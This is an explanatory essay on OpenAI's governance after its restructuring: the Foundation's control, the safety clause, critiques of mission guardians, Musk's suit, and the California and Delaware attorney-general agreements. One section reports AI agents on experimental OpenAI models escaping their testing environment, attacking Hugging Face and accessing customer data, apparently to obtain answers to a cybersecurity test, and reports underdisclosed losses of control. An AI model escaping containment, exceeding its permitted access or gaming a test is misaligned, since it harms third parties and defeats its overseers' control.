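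A committee member who says this in public is unlikely to approve everything the company proposes. But Christiano is only one member, and he has asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His appointment may not fulfil OpenAI's promise about a second Foundation-only director, because the California agreement refers to a "current" director and Christiano was not on the board when OpenAI signed it.

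### The opposite criticism

Fried and Reiter worry that the Foundation could be too powerful. They call its directors "self-appointed mission guardians" because the directors choose their own successors and investors cannot replace them. Such guardians may do too little for the mission, as most critics fear, or too much, harming both investors and the mission. Fried and Reiter have found only two companies whose investors had no way to remove such guardians, and they argue that the guardians harmed both investors and the mission in each case by doing too much.

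When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission. In July 2021 that board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew the licence of its Israeli partner. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli partner the rights to sell the ice cream there permanently, which the board had opposed.

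The other is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board fired Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, apparently in part over safety. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had opposed him left the board. Prominent safety-minded researchers later left to start rival companies.

Two cases are not much evidence, and Ben & Jerry's board had worked without a public conflict for about twenty years. Fried and Reiter admit that the directors may have had other motives, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in their paper. Even so, November 2023 is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the Foundation's legal powers. The board had complete legal control of the business, but its decision did not last a week because the employees and Microsoft could take the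 business elsewhere. Delaying a model threatens employees and Microsoft much less than firing the chief executive does, which may be why Kolter met no resistance.

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement, where a large enough majority of stockholders can remove the guardians. This protects investors from reckless guardians but would also let them remove careful ones. OpenAI's investors might want something similar before a stock-market listing. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify their terms to make a listing easier.

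### The release decision under OpenAI's own rules

OpenAI Group's board again has to choose between releasing its model on Monday and spending six more weeks on tests. Whether the model could help an amateur make a pathogen is a safety issue on any reading, so the directors are not allowed to consider the customers OpenAI would lose by waiting. They may consider whether people would benefit from having the model sooner. They could perhaps also consider the rival's launch if they think the rival's model is more dangerous, but not because OpenAI would lose sales to it.

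If the directors wait to release the model, stockholders have almost no case against them, because the certificate rules out liability for following the safety clause. Releasing it to keep the customers would breach the clause, even though Delaware's default rules would have protected that decision. A careful board might record only mission-related reasons, and a plaintiff would then have to prove that the real reason was money.

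The committee could settle the matter without a lawsuit by ordering OpenAI Group to finish the tests. Fried and Reiter think investors would struggle to challenge such an order, because the certificate puts the mission first on safety. But the committee's part-time members would have only a few days to judge inconclusive results, probably with help from the company's own staff.

If the committee allowed the release, the Foundation could still replace OpenAI Group's directors, though many of them also sit on the Foundation's board. The safety tester, who resigned in protest and owns a few thousand shares, might be the only person left who wanted to sue. The tester would have until Monday to convince a judge that the 2% threshold does not apply to the safety clause and that the directors had been considering sales.

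## What the attorneys general can enforce

The attorneys general of Delaware and California can sue over OpenAI's mission without owning a share, because their authority comes from the law of charities. The Foundation is a charity, but OpenAI Group is not. To change what the company does, an attorney general must either show that the Foundation's directors misused their power over it or use a law that applies to any business. California relied on such laws when it sued OpenAI in November 2026.

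### Why an attorney general can sue

A charity's beneficiaries are usually too numerous to sue, so the attorney general sues on their behalf. *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, written by OpenAI's critics, cites court decisions from 1967 and 1999 for California's version of this rule: a nonprofit that operates in the state for charitable purposes holds all its assets in trust for those purposes, and the attorney general must ensure it uses them that way.

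The Foundation is a Delaware corporation, but California supervises it too. In the California agreement, the state's Attorney General relied on a law that covers out-of-state charities if they do business or hold assets in California.

The two attorneys general can enforce a duty stricter than a PBC's balancing requirement. Under the agreement, the Foundation's directors must act "in support and furtherance of the Mission".

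### From the Foundation to the company

Not For Private Gain explains that this authority can reach OpenAI Group because the Foundation's directors must use its powers over the company, such as replacing the company's directors or halting a release, for the mission. An attorney general could therefore sue if they kept company directors who were undermining the mission, or if the committee let the company release a dangerous model for commercial reasons. A judge could order the Foundation to act, and the Foundation could then overrule or replace the company's board.

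This is an indirect way to challenge a decision by OpenAI Group. The attorney general would have to prove the Foundation responded to the decision wrongly, which is harder than proving the decision itself was wrong. Judges usually defer to charity directors who are honest, informed and free of conflicts, much as they do to company directors. They would probably be especially reluctant to fault a board for failing to fire someone.

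The overlap between the two boards may help an attorney general. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they cannot say they did not know what the subsidiary was doing, as directors of a parent organisation often can. If OpenAI Group's board released a model to win customers, in breach of the safety clause, these people would have known about it as directors of the charity.

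Outside safety and security, an attorney general has much weaker grounds for enforcement. OpenAI Group's directors may balance profit against the mission in ordinary business decisions, so the Foundation does not obviously breach its own duty by keeping directors who do so.

### Musk's attempt to enforce the mission himself

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor who now runs a rival AI company, tried to enforce the charity's purpose without an attorney general. His *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) asserts more than twenty claims, including breach of charitable trust, unfair competition, false advertising, racketeering and antitrust violations.

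Donors ordinarily cannot sue over how a charity uses their gifts. Musk therefore needed a right of his own, such as one arising from a gift made on terms he could enforce, so one of the claims concerns a breach of fiduciary duty "to Musk".

Musk also asked California to join the suit, which would have made standing less of a problem, but the state refused in April 2025. According to *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, the attorney general's office wrote that Musk had not adequately shown that joining would benefit the public, and that he appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. A group led by Musk had offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI that February. Musk's lawyer replied that the attorney general had misunderstood the bid, and that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was.

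The jury returned its verdict in Musk's case in May 2026, but the case could not settle OpenAI Group's current legal duties. Musk filed this complaint five months before OpenAI Group existed, so it could not have alleged that the company breached the safety clause or its balancing requirement. A verdict on one donor's claims also does not ordinarily prevent an attorney general from suing on the public's behalf.

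The trial did produce evidence that others could use. EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, wrote to Bonta during the trial to ask him to revisit his agreement with OpenAI. The coalition wanted an independent valuation of the charity's assets before any stock-market listing, and a review of whether the Foundation's governance protects it from conflicts of interest.

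### The California agreement

The California agreement is a contract of 28 short paragraphs, dated the day before the restructuring closed. Both sides signed it, and it can end only if both consent in writing. The San Francisco Superior Court decides any disputes.

OpenAI Group is not a party to the California agreement, which defines the parties as the attorney general and OpenAI, Inc., as the Foundation was then called. OpenAI Group could hardly have signed, since OpenAI did not file the company's certificate until the next day. Many of the terms concern what the company will do, so in effect the Foundation promised to make its subsidiary comply. If OpenAI Group broke one of these terms, California would have to enforce the agreement against the Foundation, which could then use its own powers over the company.

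Some terms give the attorney general information that no stockholder would get by default. OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations" for these meetings.

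The Foundation must also give 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the mission in the company's certificate
- an amendment that takes away the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces the rights of its Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The 21-day notice period does not start until the attorney general has all the material facts, and the Foundation pays for any outside experts who help review the change. The attorney general cannot veto the change but can use the period to object, negotiate or go to court. The notice requirement does not apply to model releases or to safety incidents, however serious.

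Several promises are also weaker than they look. A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, but the company's own board determines who counts as independent. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, but the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it. The paragraph about the safety clause states only that the certificate *contains* one. If the directors ignored the clause, that statement would still be true, and California might have to argue instead that the Foundation's directors had broken their promise to support the mission.

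### The Delaware statement

Delaware's attorney general, Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection, which is a different kind of document from California's. The Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's commitments as a condition of issuing it. Those commitments closely match California's. Not For Private Gain cites paragraphs in both documents for the public reports, regular meetings, notice period and experts paid for by OpenAI.

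It is less clear whether Delaware could sue on these commitments as a contract. The Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025) uses the words "settlement" and "agreement", but a press release cannot turn a statement into a contract. Jennings could argue that OpenAI made promises in exchange for the state not trying to block the restructuring. OpenAI could answer that the document only records the attorney general's position, and that the consequence of breaking a commitment is that this position may change.

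Jennings can sue the directors of a Delaware charity without a contract, which makes the difference less important. After the restructuring, she said of her office, "we are not shy to go into the courtroom to benefit the public".

### What a breach would cost OpenAI

The California agreement sets no fines and lists no remedies. If OpenAI Group failed to publish its annual report, a judge could order the Foundation to have it published. Money would be a poor remedy for most breaches, because no one can put a dollar figure on the harm that a missed meeting does to the people of California.

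California's attorney general, Bonta, could still challenge the restructuring if OpenAI withheld material facts. He agreed not to object on the condition that it had left none out, and the agreement "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". EyesOnOpenAI says that evidence from Musk's trial increasingly suggests that OpenAI did withhold material facts, though its press release does not identify a particular one.

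Even then, a judge would probably hesitate to undo the restructuring, because investors have since put many billions of dollars into the new company. An order giving the Foundation more shares or more independent directors would be easier to carry out. Under charity law, judges can also order directors to follow a charity's purpose, make them repay what they misused and, in serious cases, remove them.

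### The attack on Hugging Face

The first serious test of this oversight began in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. The agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

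Several states opened investigations of OpenAI. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 24 August, and California served one on 30 September. Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* on 2 November that Delaware had also served one. Delaware's subpoena matters most for the mission because its attorney general, Jennings, represents the Foundation's beneficiaries. A subpoena is not an accusation of breaking the law.

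California sued on 16 November. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta names both the Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants and accuses them of two kinds of wrongdoing:

- **Unfair competition.** California bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure, closely monitored environments, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems.
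- **Public nuisance.** This is an interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta says OpenAI's testing endangers any computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself.

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, Bonta alleges that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. He also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

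OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general.

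Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. He also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the violations and pay a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, which is trivial for a company worth $852 billion. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million Californians it found OpenAI had misled, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. Still, an order about how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money.

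### Why California did not lead with the mission

The two statutes cited on the front of the complaint, the unfair-competition law and the nuisance law, are not charity laws. Charity law could still enter the case indirectly, because a plaintiff can use breaches of other laws to show that a business practice was "unlawful". But Bonta's opening argument is that OpenAI misled and endangered the public, not that the Foundation neglected its purpose.

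This was probably the easier case to bring. Bonta can sue OpenAI Group directly, without having to prove what the mission requires, what the Foundation's directors were thinking, or that they were at fault. Other states have chosen similar claims. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs, for example, combined deceptive-practices law with public nuisance in a suit over ChatGPT.

The choice is therefore weak evidence of whether a charity-law claim would have succeeded. A prosecutor with an easier claim will often use it even if a harder one is also sound. Bonta may also have had a personal reason to avoid charity law, since he would have had to argue that a structure he had accepted a year earlier was failing. He arguably had a claim under the California agreement as well, because a company that withholds details of its incidents is not providing "timely information about its operations".

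The case does show that a state can act on AI safety without relying on OpenAI's mission. Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same unfair-competition law in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Google and Meta have no charitable parent or safety clause. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, also signed Not For Private Gain's statement on the restructuring. Private groups can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, and they cannot collect the penalties Bonta is seeking, but they do not need to own stock.

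If California wins, OpenAI may have to test its models more safely, which would serve the mission. But the court might not have to decide what the mission requires or whether the Foundation's directors did enough to protect it.

### The limits of this oversight

EyesOnOpenAI can write letters and Musk could ask for help, but nobody can force an attorney general to sue. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked both attorneys general that April to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk.

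Both states also benefit from having OpenAI. According to the California agreement, the company brings the state thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefits. The agreement treats moving its headquarters as seriously as changing its mission. Welcoming the restructuring, Delaware's governor said he was proud that OpenAI would "continue to call Delaware home". These benefits have not stopped either state from investigating the company, but they could make an attorney general more willing to settle.

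Expertise is another problem. Delaware hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to review the restructuring, which mostly concerned ownership and money. Judging whether a testing environment can contain hundreds of capable agents requires different expertise. The Foundation has to pay for California's experts only when they review a change that requires 21 days' notice, so California must fund everyday safety oversight itself.

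Voters in both states elect their attorney general, and a successor may care less about OpenAI. A future California attorney general and the Foundation could agree to cancel the California agreement without asking a judge or the public. The Foundation's duties under charity law would remain, but California would lose its right to the meetings and the 21 days' notice.

### The release decision and the attorneys general

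Suppose OpenAI Group's board votes to release its new model on Monday without the six extra weeks of tests, and the Safety and Security Committee does not object. An attorney general has standing to sue the Foundation's directors but may not know there are grounds to, because a release does not require notice and the next quarterly meeting could be two months away.

The safety tester could call the attorney general's office over the weekend. The office's lawyers would then have to convince a judge before Monday that the Foundation's directors had betrayed the mission by allowing the release, and that it should be blocked. They would probably lose, because the test results were inconclusive and a committee had considered them. Even after the attack on Hugging Face had caused harm, California took about four months to sue.

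An attorney general would have a better chance after the release, because they could subpoena the minutes and emails. If these showed that the directors had discussed the customers they would lose by waiting, the state could argue that people who sat on both boards knew of a breach of the safety clause and did nothing. A judge could then order the Foundation to have the model withdrawn, but this would not remove any pathogen that someone had already made with it.

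The unfair-competition law might offer a simpler case. If OpenAI had told the public that it always finishes its biological safety tests before a release, and then broke that promise, California could sue regardless of what the directors were thinking. But this claim depends on OpenAI having made the promise, which gives the company a reason to promise less.
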